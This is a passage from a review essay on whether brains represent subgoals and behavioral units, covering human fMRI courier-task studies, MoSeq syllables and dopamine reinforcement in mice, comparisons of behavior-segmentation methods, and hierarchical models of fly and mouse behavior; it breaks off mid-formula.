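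In the follow-up's second experiment, with 40 people, each jump changed both distances. The researchers expected the medial prefrontal cortex to respond to both kinds of error, but it responded only to changes in the total trip. They found no response to the subgoal even with a lenient statistical threshold. The two kinds of error were moderately correlated (0.31), which makes a small effect harder to detect. Participants also lost points for wasted distance, which may have kept their attention on the whole trip.

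Other tasks have given different answers. *Divide and Conquer* (Diuk, Schapiro and colleagues, 2013) describes a gambling game in which 28 people chose one of two casinos and then played two of its four slot machines. They won 10 cents if their points reached the casino's target and lost 10 cents otherwise. The second machine's result determined both how well that machine had paid and whether the player had won, and a poor payout could still be enough to win. Activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, followed the prediction errors for both outcomes at once. Perhaps people can track two levels together when the screen shows them separately, as it did in the casino game but not in the courier task.

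*Electrophysiological responses of medial prefrontal cortex to feedback at different levels* (Shahnazian, Shulver and Holroyd, 2018), an EEG study, found nearly the reverse of the 40-person result. The EEG response depended on whether low-level feedback was good or bad but, to the researchers' surprise, not on the high-level reward.

Recordings from single neurons make it less likely that the response to subgoals is a statistical fluke. In *Neuronal encoding in prefrontal cortex during hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Chiang and Wallis (2018) trained two monkeys on a version of the courier task and recorded from three frontal areas. A few neurons, all in the anterior cingulate cortex, encoded the pseudo-reward prediction error, while many more carried information about the main goal. The response to subgoals is probably real, but it is small, and nobody has established how it depends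 on the task.

### Where people place their own subgoals

The package was an obvious subgoal. To see how people divide up a sequence without one, Schapiro, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Neural representations of events arise from temporal community structure*, had people watch a stream of images whose order followed a hidden network. According to *Facilitating open-science with realistic fMRI simulation*, the network linked 15 abstract images in three tightly connected communities of five. After each image, any of four images could come next, with equal probability. Only two images in each community linked outside it, so the stream left a community about once every ten images.

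People marked the moves between communities as natural breaks, and fMRI showed that their brains had come to represent the communities. Surprise can't explain this in any simple way, because a move out of a community was exactly as probable as any other available move. But people weren't pursuing a goal in the stream, so segments can be decodable from brain activity even when they are unrelated to subgoals.

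The form these representations take is less settled. *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience* reports that single neurons in patients with implanted electrodes gradually came to reflect the network behind a sequence of images. *Incidental learning of predictive temporal context within cortical representations of visual shape* used fMRI and found that images from different communities were easier to tell apart than images from the same community in 14 brain areas, but harder to tell apart in 13 others.

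Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, studied people who had a destination. They define the best set of subgoals as the one that lets an agent find solutions to new tasks in the fewest attempts, averaged over all the tasks it might face. In the four rooms, the best subgoals are the doorways. Bad subgoals can be worse than none. A simulated agent with ready-made routines for walking into corners learned more slowly than one with no routines.

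In the first of four experiments, 40 people learned a town of ten locations by memorizing which ones were neighbors, without seeing a map. They then chose a place for a bus stop they could ride to from anywhere. The town had two halves joined by a single link, and people picked the two locations at the ends of that link 4.4 times as often as the others, after adjusting for chance. Familiarity doesn't explain this, since every location had three neighbors and came up about equally often in training. But a stop near the middle saves the most steps, so someone who planned every route from start to finish would also put it there. The result shows that people had worked out the town's layout.

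The next two experiments come closer to planning. Ten people had to name locations on the shortest route between two places, and they tended to name the bottleneck first. In another group of 21, people judged whether a given location was on the route, and they answered faster when it was the bottleneck. Solway and colleagues take this to mean that people plan from region to region before filling in the steps. That may be right, but the bottleneck is also an easy case. It is on the route whenever the start and the destination are in different halves, which a person can tell without planning the route or aiming for the bottleneck. People had also made deliveries through the town, so they had probably passed the bottleneck more often than most places. (The researchers ruled out an effect of how often each location appeared as a question, but that is a different kind of frequency.)

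*Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* uses a different model to reproduce the preference for naming the bottleneck first. This model groups locations into clusters and plans across the links between them. So even if people plan hierarchically, this preference doesn't show that they use the hierarchy Solway and colleagues call optimal.

The last experiment is harder to explain away. It used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between pegs under strict rules. The possible arrangements fall into three regions, one for each position of the largest disk. Some problems have two equally short solutions, one that crosses a single boundary between regions and one that crosses two. Of 35 people, 17 used the single-boundary solution more often and seven used the other one more often. If people were simply drawn to bottlenecks, they would have preferred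 the two-boundary solution, which passes through more of them. They may just have wanted to move the largest and most restricted disk straight to its destination, but that would itself be a subgoal.

#### Is the simple rule enough?

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, argue that people choose subgoals to save thinking. For a given way of planning, they score a set of subgoals by

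−(steps in the route) − (time spent searching for it)

averaged over all the trips someone might have to make. The saving can be large. If every junction offers three new corridors, searching six junctions ahead means checking up to 1,092 places. With a good halfway point, two searches of three junctions each check at most 78. It depends on how the person searches, though. For someone who wanders at random, a subgoal makes things worse, because they may well stumble on the destination without passing through it.

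Most earlier studies used one or two hand-picked layouts. Correa and colleagues tested 806 people on 30 networks drawn at random from 1,676, so their results are much more general. Their account fit people's choices better than rival theories of how subgoals ought to be chosen, but betweenness fit even better. Betweenness is the count of shortest routes through a place, which Şimşek and Barto used to find doorways.

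Correa and colleagues see betweenness as a shortcut that approximates their ideal, and their analysis shows why it would be a sensible one. But the data would fit equally well if people preferred central places and never considered how much computation planning takes. *Learning to Decompose* (2025) reports that neural networks develop humanlike subgoal preferences when they learn to navigate graphs. A preference for good subgoals can therefore come from learning routes, without a separate step for evaluating subgoals.

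### Observers agree with one another

People also segment what others do. In the 1970s the psychologist Darren Newtson asked viewers to press a button whenever one meaningful action in a film ended and another began. Viewers largely agreed on where the boundaries were. Jeffrey Zacks and colleagues later found that when people marked both large and small units in everyday activities such as making a bed, the boundaries of the large units tended to line up with those of small ones. Brain activity changes around these boundaries even when people watch without being told to look for them.

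Zacks and colleagues proposed that viewers keep a running model of the current activity and update it when their predictions start to fail. Activities often become less predictable when someone finishes one thing and starts another, so viewers should often perceive boundaries where the actor's goals change. Still, agreement among viewers is poor evidence that they have found the actor's subgoals, because they all see the same film and visible changes in movement can lead them to the same boundary. People also agreed about the breaks in Schapiro's stream of images, which had no actor in it.

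If a film shows a cook putting down a knife and walking to the fridge, most viewers would probably mark a boundary there. That boundary matches a change of subgoal if the cook has finished chopping. But if the cook is fetching another onion, the subgoal is still to chop the vegetables, and the viewers have agreed on a boundary where the subgoal didn't change.

To test whether viewers' segments match the actor's subgoals, a researcher needs a record of the actor's intentions that doesn't come from the film. The cook could write down a plan beforehand, or follow one of two sets of instructions that call for the same movements but different subgoals. Asking the cook to mark up the film afterward would be less useful, because the cook could rely on the same visible cues as other viewers. The courier task provides such a record, since its instructions set the subgoal.

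### From brain signals to behavior

The human evidence shows a weak form of decodable correspondence. Brain responses in the courier task depend on the distance to a known subgoal, as a hierarchical model predicts. But these responses are averages over many jumps and many people, and finding a difference between averages is a much weaker result than reading one person's current subgoal from their brain activity.

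The correspondence is causal only if the signal also affects what people do. The researchers moved the package but did not alter the brain's response to it, and they saw little sign that the response affected behavior. In the follow-up's first experiment, people took 700 milliseconds to move again after the package jumped closer and 660 milliseconds after it jumped to a place at the same distance, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second, errors about the subgoal had no significant effect on the speed or accuracy of the next move. A stronger test would disrupt activity in the medial prefrontal cortex just as the package jumps. If that activity guides people toward the subgoal, the disruption should impair their steering toward the package more than their choice between two complete routes.

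## Are behavioral syllables units in the mouse brain?

In the courier experiments, researchers moved the package and recorded how the brain responded. In mice, they can also do the reverse, changing a brain signal while the animal makes a particular movement and then checking whether it makes that movement more often. This requires software that recognizes the movement within a fraction of a second. One such program is Motion Sequencing (MoSeq), which divides a mouse's behavior into syllables.

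### How MoSeq finds a syllable

Wiltschko and others in Sandeep Robert Datta's laboratory at Harvard introduced MoSeq in 2015. In *Understanding the composition of behavior*, Datta (2019) traces the idea behind it to ethologists, the biologists who proposed that animals build behavior from a stock of short, repeated movements.

A depth camera above the arena measures the height of each visible point on the mouse 30 times a second. Software finds the mouse in each frame, cuts out an 80-by-80-pixel square around it, and rotates the square so the mouse always faces the same way. This keeps the animal's posture and discards its location and heading. Principal component analysis, a standard way to summarize many related numbers with a few, then reduces the 6,400 pixel heights to ten numbers.

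The next step is an autoregressive hidden Markov model. Its hidden variable is the syllable, and each syllable has its own rule for how posture changes from frame to frame:

posture now = A · (the last three postures) + b + noise

The matrix A and the vector b differ between syllables, so each syllable is a pattern of change. One might carry the body upward into a rear, while another keeps it still. The model also contains a table of the probabilities that one syllable will follow another, which Datta calls the grammar. Researchers fit similar models to find options, but the policies of those options depend on the agent's surroundings, which MoSeq's model does not include.

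As in option fitting, the program alternates between labeling the frames and revising the rules. It also infers the number of syllables. This number grows with the amount of data, so Datta says there is no fixed answer to how many a mouse has. When a mouse spends half an hour in an empty bucket, about 40 syllables typically cover 95% of its behavior. Every frame gets exactly one label, so in Datta's example, a mouse that walked while chewing gum would have a separate syllable for doing both.

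The most important setting here is the *stickiness*, which makes each syllable more likely to continue into the next frame. A median length of 400 milliseconds, or 12 frames, corresponds to a 94% chance of continuing at each frame, because 0.944¹² is about one half.

Suppose a mouse has been standing still and its back starts to rise by 0.8 cm per frame. The "pause" syllable predicts no change, the "rear" syllable predicts this rise, and both allow for random errors with a standard deviation of 0.4 cm. Each rising frame then favors the rear by about 7.4 to 1. Suppose also that there are 37 syllables, that the other 36 are equally likely to come next, and that continuing the pause is about 600 times as likely beforehand as switching to the rear. A cut then takes four rising frames, which together favor the rear by about 3,000 to 1, because three favor it by only about 400 to 1. If the chance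 of continuing were only 50%, two frames would be enough. The stickiness the user sets therefore helps determine how long a change in movement must last before it counts as a new syllable.

Datta argues that the sub-second scale is not arbitrary, because the depth recordings visibly fall into blocks of that length before anyone fits a model. A model with switches also predicted new behavior better than one that treated movement as a single continuous process. This is evidence of predictive correspondence, although Datta expects that a deep neural network would predict better than MoSeq but be harder to interpret.

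### Recordings and lesions in the striatum

If the brain builds behavior from syllables, some part of it should keep track of them. In 2018, Markowitz and others in the same laboratory looked for this in the dorsolateral striatum, a deep brain region that helps select actions. According to Datta's summary, activity there reflected both the current syllable and the grammar, and it contained a rhythm that accompanied switches between syllables, which makes this a case of decodable correspondence.

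The researchers also damaged the region in some mice. These mice still produced the usual syllables but put them together differently. The effect was clearest with the smell of a fox. Healthy mice respond to it by freezing and keeping away from the source, and according to Datta they do this by reordering the syllables of ordinary exploration, without adding new ones. Mice with the damage did not show these fear responses.

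The lesions therefore show that the region is necessary for arranging syllables into useful sequences, but suggest that the syllables themselves are produced at least partly elsewhere. They don't show whether the brain's own units begin and end where MoSeq puts the boundaries, because damage to a region that arranges movements would disturb sequences under almost any way of dividing the behavior.

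### Dopamine rises and falls with the syllables

In *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward*, Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues (2023) measured dopamine in the same region. Dopamine is a chemical signal that often rises in tasks with rewards when an outcome is better than expected. The researchers gave striatal cells a protein that glows more brightly when dopamine binds to it and recorded the light through an optical fiber. Fourteen mice explored an empty arena in the dark, with no task, food or cues. MoSeq found 37 common syllables with a median length of 400 milliseconds.

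On average, dopamine dipped as one syllable ended and peaked during the next. The typical peak was nearly as large as the response to unexpected chocolate (2.12 versus 2.36 in standardized units), though the chocolate figure comes from only ten responses.

Markowitz and colleagues trained classifiers to identify which syllable the mouse was performing from the size and shape of the signal during the syllable's first 300 milliseconds, but the classifiers failed. Two kinds of rear could have quite different average signals, while a turn and a bout of investigation could have similar ones. As in the courier task, differences appeared only in averages over many repetitions.

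Dopamine was more informative about later behavior. When a syllable came with an unusually large dopamine peak, the mouse used that syllable more over the next several minutes, and its choice of syllables was less predictable for several seconds. These effects are modest. When a model used past dopamine to predict how often mice would use each syllable, its predictions had a correlation of 0.20 with actual use, compared with 0.04 when the researchers shifted the dopamine recordings in time.

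### Reinforcing one syllable

These results could all arise even if the brain did not use syllables as units, because MoSeq divides behavior where movement changes, and any brain signal that responded to sudden changes in movement would line up with those divisions. Markowitz and colleagues therefore tested whether dopamine could change the use of one syllable.

They used 20 mice whose dopamine neurons released dopamine in response to blue light, and 12 control mice that lacked the light-sensitive protein. A version of MoSeq labeled each frame as it arrived, and detected a target syllable when its probability stayed above a threshold for three frames in a row. The system delivered a 250-millisecond pulse of light on three quarters of these detections, so that the researchers could compare the same syllable with and without light. They had calibrated the pulse in other mice so that the dopamine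 it released matched natural peaks. They targeted six syllables in each mouse, one at a time, with a day of recording before and after each day of stimulation.

Mice with the light-sensitive protein increased their use of the target more than the controls did, and the increase persisted in the next day's sessions, when there was no light. Other syllables did not increase in the same way, including those that resembled the target in speed and those that tended to occur just before or after it. The light did not make the mice switch syllables immediately, change their movement at that moment, or give them a preference for one part of the arena.

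Markowitz and colleagues counted a mouse as a learner if its average increase was greater than that of every control animal, and nine of the 20 mice met this standard. They used those nine to test whether learning was specific to the target. That selection is reasonable, because a mouse that learned nothing can't show whether learning is specific, but it makes the evidence for specificity narrower than if it came from all 20. The differences between mice were at least partly systematic, since mice whose syllable use depended more on their own natural dopamine also tended to learn more from the light.

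This is much stronger evidence than alignment in time. The experimenters chose the target syllable, and a mouse could increase just that syllable only if its brain could distinguish it from the mouse's other behavior. A general response to abrupt movement couldn't produce this result, because the same dopamine pulse increased different syllables depending on when it arrived.

It is harder to tell whether the brain uses the same boundaries as MoSeq. Although the light covered only part of each target syllable, the mice went on to perform the whole syllable more often and kept it intact. Markowitz and colleagues speculate that syllables are natural units the brain uses to structure action. However, in a separate experiment with five mice, light delivered only during unusually fast performances of the target made later performances faster, and light during unusually slow performances made later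 ones slower. Dopamine can thus reinforce a range of speeds within a syllable, even though such a range would not normally be considered a separate unit.

A direct test would use a target that cuts across MoSeq's boundaries, such as the second half of a turn followed by the first half of a rear. If the brain's units match MoSeq's, mice should find this combination harder to learn than a whole syllable, or should start making complete turns and complete rears more often. If they learned it just as easily and reproduced only the two halves, the boundaries would have no special role in learning.

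The experiment is also not a full test of causal correspondence. A full test would change the activity that represents the current syllable. For instance, if the pattern for "turn left" were replaced with the pattern for "rear", the mouse should rear. Markowitz and colleagues instead changed dopamine, which does not identify the syllable. Their result shows that the brain can distinguish the target from other syllables and use the difference to guide later behavior, but it does not show which activity distinguishes them.

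### Other ways to cut up the same mouse

If syllables are units in the brain, different methods should tend to find the same ones. Several methods now start from ordinary video. Tracking software marks points on the animal, such as its nose, ears and tail base, and a second program divides the movement of those *keypoints* into states. MotionMapper and B-SOiD describe the movement around each frame and group similar frames. VAME first trains a neural network to compress short stretches of movement.

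*Keypoint-MoSeq* (Weinreb, Pearl et al., 2024) adapted MoSeq to keypoint data. The original model had failed on this data because keypoints jitter even when a mouse stands still, and the model treated the jitter as new syllables. Smoothing the data removed the jitter but also blurred the real transitions. Keypoint-MoSeq estimates the noise in each keypoint along with the animal's true posture, so if the tail base suddenly jumps while nothing else moves, the model can treat the jump as a tracking error.

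On the same recordings of mice in an open arena, states from the three rival methods had median lengths of 33 to 100 milliseconds, compared with about 400 for Keypoint-MoSeq. The video ran at 30 frames a second, so a median of 33 milliseconds means that at least half of the states lasted a single frame. Keypoint-MoSeq usually reported two transitions per rear, one into it and one out of it, while B-SOiD reported five to ten because it switched between different rearing states and between rearing and other behavior. Both methods indicated the mouse's height about equally well, so B-SOiD captured the content of the behavior but broke it into fragments.

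Sensors on the animals' heads provided an independent check. Acceleration and head angle tended to change abruptly at Keypoint-MoSeq's boundaries, but much less so, or not at all, at the other methods' boundaries. Dopamine usually rose at the start of a Keypoint-MoSeq syllable but was mostly flat at the start of the other methods' states.

However, Weinreb and colleagues adjusted the stickiness for each dataset to produce the median length of 400 milliseconds. Comparing the lengths therefore shows that users can tune Keypoint-MoSeq to produce longer states. Only the sensor and dopamine data indicate whether the resulting boundaries are better.

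Keypoint-MoSeq placed its boundaries without using dopamine data, so the agreement between those boundaries and dopamine is evidence that their timing is meaningful. But if researchers prefer a method because it fits brain recordings, they can't count the same fit as independent support for that method's units. The recordings also came from the 2023 dopamine study, in which the original MoSeq had already found the pattern. New brain recordings from a laboratory that had no part in developing MoSeq would be a better test.

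#### What independent comparisons found

Mlost, Dawli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of unsupervised learning algorithms for the classification of behavior*, tested three of the same programs on their own videos, along with one called BFA. Their median lengths look quite different:

| Method | Weinreb and colleagues | Mlost and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Keypoint-MoSeq | about 400 ms | 720 ms |
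| B-SOiD | 33–100 ms | 440 ms |
| VAME | 33–100 ms | 460 ms |
| MotionMapper | 33–100 ms | not tested |
| BFA | not tested | 680 ms |

B-SOiD and VAME therefore don't always produce very short states. The two groups used different frame rates and tracked different points on the body, and either difference could affect how long the states last. Weinreb and colleagues tried a wide range of settings for the rival programs and still got very short states, so the recordings may be part of the explanation.

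Mlost and colleagues also compared the states with hand-assigned labels. Keypoint-MoSeq and B-SOiD did about equally well, followed by BFA and then VAME. Mlost and colleagues considered Keypoint-MoSeq the most robust and versatile of the four. B-SOiD, which found only 12 kinds of state compared with Keypoint-MoSeq's 24, was the most consistent from one mouse to another. The consistency comparison used only three mice.

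Human labels are an imperfect standard for a program that doesn't use them. Blau, Schaffer and colleagues (*A study of animal action segmentation algorithms*, 2024) fitted Keypoint-MoSeq to recordings of a fly and found 37 states. When they matched each state to one of five labeled behaviors, the overlap was good, though lower than for models trained on the labels. They point out that Keypoint-MoSeq finds statistical regularities in movement, which may not match the categories people use. A low score could mean that the program missed something, or that the human category combines several movements.

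Social behavior is a harder case. *Learning When Visual Context Matters for Mouse Behavior Analysis* (Li, Ke and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on recordings of one, two and three mice. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the labeled behaviors. ResiFuse, the paper's own method, adds information from the video on frames that its posture model represents poorly. Its scores are for the best amount of video in each case.

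| Method | One mouse | Two mice | Three mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keypoint-MoSeq | 0.650 | 0.447 | 0.440 |
| ResiFuse | **0.655** | 0.555 | **0.537** |
| Hand-designed features | 0.589 | **0.701** | 0.469 |

The behaviors differ between the recordings, so the fall from left to right may partly reflect harder labels. But Keypoint-MoSeq nearly matched the best method with one mouse and fell well behind with two or three. Timescale may be part of the reason. Su, Li and Wu (2026), in *MICE*, note that a paw step takes tens of milliseconds, while an attack lasts several seconds. At 400 milliseconds per syllable, a four-second attack would span about ten syllables.

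Fine cutting alone shouldn't lower these scores much, though, because Li and colleagues let several segments count toward the same behavior. A more likely problem is that one syllable can occur in several behaviors. A mouse may run much the same way whether it is chasing another mouse or crossing the arena, and the difference lies in what the other mouse is doing. Tracking is also less reliable when mice block the camera's view of one another.

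Keypoint-MoSeq can help identify social behaviors. In their own test on pairs of mice, Weinreb and colleagues found that every run produced at least one syllable specific to mounting, one to investigation and one to attack, although a syllable typical of attack may not cover the whole attack. The rival methods each picked out only one of these behaviors consistently.

### How much depends on the observer's choices?

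Keypoint-MoSeq also segments the same data slightly differently depending on its random starting point. Weinreb and colleagues typically ran it 20 times and developed a score that favors the runs whose rules best explain the postures inferred in the others. This is a sensible way to pick a typical result, but it can't show that the result is right, because every run shares the same assumptions about what a syllable is.

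One of those assumptions is that there are syllables to find. To check whether the program finds syllables where there are none, Weinreb and colleagues generated artificial movements from a model with a single rule and no switches. Keypoint-MoSeq did not find distinct syllables in these data, which is reassuring. Datta reports a similar result for the original program. But Weinreb and colleagues' rule was linear, the same kind that Keypoint-MoSeq uses within a syllable. Real bodies can move in smooth ways that no single linear rule describes, and the program might approximate such a movement with several rules in a row, as short straight lines can approximate a curve. A stricter control would use smooth, nonlinear movements without switches.

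Flies show how this could happen. At its shortest timescales, Keypoint-MoSeq divided a fast-walking fly's stride into six phases. With more stickiness it found two phases, which matched the alternating steps of the fly's legs, and with still more it grouped the whole stride into one unit. Each description captures something real about walking, and the program did not select one.

Mouse behavior also has structure at more than one timescale. When Weinreb and colleagues shortened the target syllable length, the program picked out small head movements in time with the animal's breathing. These movements coexist with the 400-millisecond syllables, so finding syllables at that scale doesn't show that the brain organizes movement mainly at that scale.

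Agreement between laboratories about the timescale can be misleading for the same reason. In *DISSeCT*, Fayat, Sarraudy and colleagues (2025) used a different method, changepoint detection on signals from motion sensors attached to rats' heads. Their median segment lasted 377 milliseconds, but this doesn't independently confirm the timescale found in mice, because they had calibrated the algorithm to give a median of 300 to 400 milliseconds, in line with that earlier work. Their segments did correspond to recognizable movements, such as grooming strokes and head turns, which is better evidence for the segmentation than the segments' length.

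The categories also depend on what the camera records. When Weinreb and colleagues gave the program keypoints in three dimensions rather than two, it placed boundaries at similar times but divided the behavior into more syllables. One turning syllable became three, depending on how the mouse held its head, and one rearing syllable became six. So the timing of the boundaries seems fairly robust, but the list of syllables depends partly on the equipment. Anyone who claims that the brain has a unit for each syllable must therefore say which list they mean.

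### Discrete labels and continuous signals

The brain may not sort movement into distinct units. Researchers have found cells in the striatum whose activity varies with an animal's speed, the phase of a limb's stride or the fine actions of the forelimbs. These features vary continuously, both within and between syllables.

This complicates the decoding results. Syllables differ in speed and posture, so a probe could identify many of them from cells that track only speed and posture, much as it could identify segments from the memorizer's step count. To show that the striatum encodes the syllable itself, researchers would need to compare equally large changes in movement, only some of which cross a syllable boundary. If the brain has discrete units, activity should change more at the boundaries.

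The dopamine comparison comes close to such a test but doesn't settle the matter. When Weinreb and colleagues averaged the dopamine signal around random moments within each Keypoint-MoSeq syllable instead of around its start, the pattern changed markedly, so the signal is related to the starts in some way. But the starts are also when the body's movement changes most sharply.

Markowitz and colleagues argue that dopamine does not simply reflect movement. Its peaks were only weakly related to the movements within a syllable, and two syllables with similar speeds could have different average dopamine signals. Dopamine did vary with speed, however. When the mouse moved faster, dopamine was lower over periods shorter than ten seconds and higher over longer periods.

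The brain could also use discrete and continuous codes together, for example by selecting a turn as a unit and setting its speed separately. The reinforcement experiments fit this account well, since dopamine could change either how often a mouse performed a syllable or how quickly. They would also fit an account in which the striatum represents a continuous range of movements and dopamine reinforces whichever part of the range it coincides with. MoSeq's syllables would then be the parts of that range the mouse uses most often, and the boundaries between them might have little significance in the mouse's brain.

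### A movement is not a subgoal

Even if future experiments settle all of this in MoSeq's favor and show that activating one group of neurons reliably produces one syllable from start to finish, they would establish causal correspondence for a unit of movement. They would not show that the mouse had a subgoal, because a syllable is a way of moving the body, regardless of the outcome the movement serves.

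MoSeq can't tell what a movement is for, because its first steps remove the mouse's location and heading. A run to water and a run home can be the same syllable. A mouse with a single aim, such as reaching the water, may also go through dozens of syllables on the way, and it would need different ones if an obstacle stood in its path. (Keypoint-MoSeq has an experimental version that takes location into account, but knowing where a mouse is doesn't reveal where it is trying to go.)

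Markowitz and colleagues built a reinforcement learning model in which the state is the current syllable, the action is the choice of the next one, and the reward is dopamine. After the model was trained on the recorded dopamine, its preferences among syllables resembled the mice's real transitions, and the researchers conclude that mice arrange their behavior as if to maximize dopamine. Although the model treats dopamine as a reward, this conclusion is about how mice learn which movements to repeat. It doesn't require a mouse to represent dopamine, or anything else, as an outcome to aim for. The researchers also list several possible sources of the dopamine signal, including errors in predicting the mouse's own actions, and their data don't distinguish among them.

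The fox odor experiment is more suggestive. The smell gave the mice a reason to avoid part of the arena, and the change in their behavior was in the order of their syllables. If the mice were pursuing a goal, the evidence was in how they combined syllables, so subgoals are more likely to appear in longer states built from syllables than in the syllables themselves.

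## Do an animal's small actions group into goals?

If a mouse has an aim, such as investigating an object, that aim should show in how the mouse's syllables combine over several seconds or minutes. The idea that behavior has layers is much older than MoSeq. In *The Study of Instinct* (1951), the ethologist Niko Tinbergen described the breeding behavior of the male stickleback, a small fish, as a hierarchy. Reproduction was at the top, fighting, nest building, mating and care of the young were below it, and particular acts, such as biting a rival, were below those. Richard Dawkins proposed in 1976 that hierarchy might be a general principle of animal behavior, partly because it is an efficient way to organize a complicated system.

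Tinbergen grouped acts by their purpose. A statistical program can group them only by which acts tend to follow which, so its groups may differ from his.

### The long memory of flies

For *Predictability and hierarchy in Drosophila behavior* (2016), Berman, Bialek and Shaevitz filmed 59 male fruit flies for an hour each in a nearly featureless round arena. Their software sorted the flies' movements into 117 recurring actions, such as grooming the right wing, and counted about 640,000 transitions between them.

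They compared these sequences with a *Markov chain*, in which the next action depends only on the current one. In a Markov chain, a table of single-step probabilities determines every longer forecast, and the current action soon stops being informative. The flies' tables implied an average memory of 29 transitions. With that memory, the most persistent part of a forecast falls to 37% of its initial strength after 29 transitions and to 3% after 100. In the actual recordings, a fly's current action still carried information about what it would do 1,000 transitions later. (Berman and colleagues put this at about 20 minutes, but their own totals imply about 10,800 transitions an hour, which would make it closer to six.)

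Something inside the fly must therefore change slowly and affect what it does. This could be hunger, but the fly could also be growing tired or getting used to the arena, and neither of those is a goal.

To look for a hierarchy, Berman and colleagues sorted the 117 actions into groups Z that maximize

I(Z; action τ transitions later) − β · I(Z; current action)

where I is the amount of information that one variable carries about another. The first term favors groups that help with forecasting, and the second penalizes unnecessary detail. The researchers solved this separately for different numbers of groups, up to 25. The solutions didn't have to fit inside one another, but larger numbers of groups mostly came from splitting existing groups. Alba, Berman and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring a strongly non–Markovian animal behavior*, later generalized the method.

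This is good evidence that the behavior has a hierarchy, but it differs from Tinbergen's because it groups movements by similarity, regardless of their purpose. The six-group version consists of idling, slow movements, locomotion, front-body movements, rear-body movements and side-leg movements. Berman and colleagues conclude that flies control their movements through a hierarchy, but recordings of behavior can't show that on their own. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) builds such control into a model fly, where an intrinsic drive acts on units of locomotion and fixed controllers move the joints. Even if the model predicts the behavior of real flies well, researchers would still have to find the drive in the fly.

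### States made of syllables

Weinreb, Kannan and colleagues (2026), from Datta's laboratory, make a bolder claim about mice in *Spontaneous behavior is a succession of self-directed tasks*. Their method, shMoSeq, adds a slower hidden variable, the *behavioral state*, on top of syllables. Each state is a table of the probabilities that one syllable will follow another. Every syllable can occur in every state, so only the order of the syllables distinguishes the states.

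Suppose a mouse following a wall runs after 60% of its turns, and a mouse investigating something runs after 10%. Each turn followed by a run then favors wall following by 6 to 1. If the model makes a change of state 100 times less likely than no change, two such pairs (36 to 1) aren't enough evidence to infer a change, but three (216 to 1) are. If each syllable lasts 400 milliseconds, three pairs take 2.4 seconds, so very brief changes in the order of syllables don't change the inferred state.

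Datta Lab's *Why is my mouse doing that?* (2026), a post on the laboratory's website, reports that in an open arena, shMoSeq finds a small number of states, each lasting from seconds to minutes. Putting unfamiliar objects in the arena adds a couple of states, and so does letting mice interact. Each state corresponds to a way of engaging with the walls, the floor, an object, another mouse, or the mouse's own body. The method doesn't build in this correspondence, because it defines a state only by the order of syllables. The correspondence suggested to Weinreb that a mouse left to itself carries out a series of tasks it has set itself.

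Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior*, analyze one of the fitted models, which covers mice both alone and in company. It has 100 syllables and five states, labeled "grooming", "local investigation", "social engagement", "exploratory locomotion 1" and "exploratory locomotion 2". The last two are evidently different ways of moving around the arena, but both are labeled as exploration. So even by the researchers' own labels, states and tasks don't match one to one.

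### Recordings and lesions in the prefrontal cortex

Trained animals need the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, to organize their actions around changing rewards. Weinreb and colleagues therefore checked whether its activity also follows the states of untrained behavior. They found that it encodes the mouse's current state more strongly than the details of movement. An earlier conference abstract, Weinreb's *Prefrontal cortex represents spontaneous behavior as a succession of tasks* (2025), also reports that the states line up with distinct periods of prefrontal activity, and that the mouse's movements can't explain the match.

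The region also encodes different information in different states. While a mouse runs along a wall, prefrontal activity mainly reflects the mouse's position and movement relative to the wall. When the mouse enters another state, that information fades and is replaced by information relevant to the new activity. This is a clear case of decodable correspondence, and it is more informative than finding that a probe can decode a state's label, because it suggests that the mouse treats different facts as important in different states.

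*Prefrontal cortex encodes behavior states decoupled from motor execution* (Välikangas et al., 2026) reports a similar finding in rats. According to a summary from the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit, prefrontal activity anticipated the rats' behavior and changed slowly, which suggests that it represents high-level goals. But such a signal could also reflect alertness or a readiness to change activity.

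The lesion results add causal evidence that the states depend on the brain as well as the arena. When the researchers damaged the medial prefrontal cortex, the states became less distinct and the timescales of behavior grew shorter. If walls and objects alone determined the order of syllables, as the beach shapes the path of Simon's ant, this damage should have made little difference to mice that could still sense and move normally. *From syllables to states* (2026), a commentary on the work, proposes that the prefrontal cortex mainly encodes states while the dorsolateral striatum controls the order of actions.

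But the lesions don't show that the states involve aims. Damage that made mice easier to distract, or less interested in objects, could also shorten the states and make them harder to tell apart. A more specific test would recreate the prefrontal activity seen during wall following while a mouse is in the middle of the arena. If that activity controls the state, the mouse should head for a wall, or at least start ordering its syllables as it does when it is beside a wall.

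In its post, Datta Lab acknowledges that it can't directly prove that the states are self-directed tasks, because that requires inferring an inner meaning from outward behavior. It presents the prefrontal recordings as evidence that the idea "isn't entirely unreasonable". The paper's title states the idea as a fact, but the post's wording fits the evidence better.

### What a hierarchical Markov model asserts

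According to Vastola and Rajan, a hierarchical Markov model describes an animal that is always in exactly one combination of syllable and state. The mouse model has 500 such combinations. The animal moves between them at fixed rates, so the probabilities p of the combinations change over time according to

dp/dt = H p

where each off-diagonal entry of the matrix H is the rate of switching from one combination to another. Given the current combination, the animal's earlier behavior makes no difference to what it does next.

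Hidden states reconcile this model with the long memory of real animals. Vastola and Rajan treat a long memory as a sign that the model needs more states, and in the mouse model the slowest changes come from switches between states. But with enough hidden states, a Markov model can imitate practically any dependence on the past, including the step count of the memorizer in the grid, so a good fit doesn't show what the hidden states are.

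With fixed rates, the model also can't represent finishing a task. Suppose a mouse investigates an object for ten seconds on average. If its rate of leaving is the same throughout, its chance of stopping in the next second is just under 10%, whether it started one second ago or thirty. The rate can depend on the current syllable, but not on whether the mouse has learned what it wanted to know. An option's stopping rule, by contrast, can depend on what the agent has achieved, such as opening a door. If the recordings showed that mice tended to leave an object soon after sniffing every side of it, however long that took, this would be evidence of a task that the model can't represent.

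Vastola and Rajan are open about a related limit, which is that the model doesn't explain why an animal's rates are what they are. They also warn that the results depend on how finely the observer divides the behavior. One of their measures, the entropy production rate, captures how strange a film of the behavior would look in reverse. For a ring of syllables with forward rate f and backward rate r, it is

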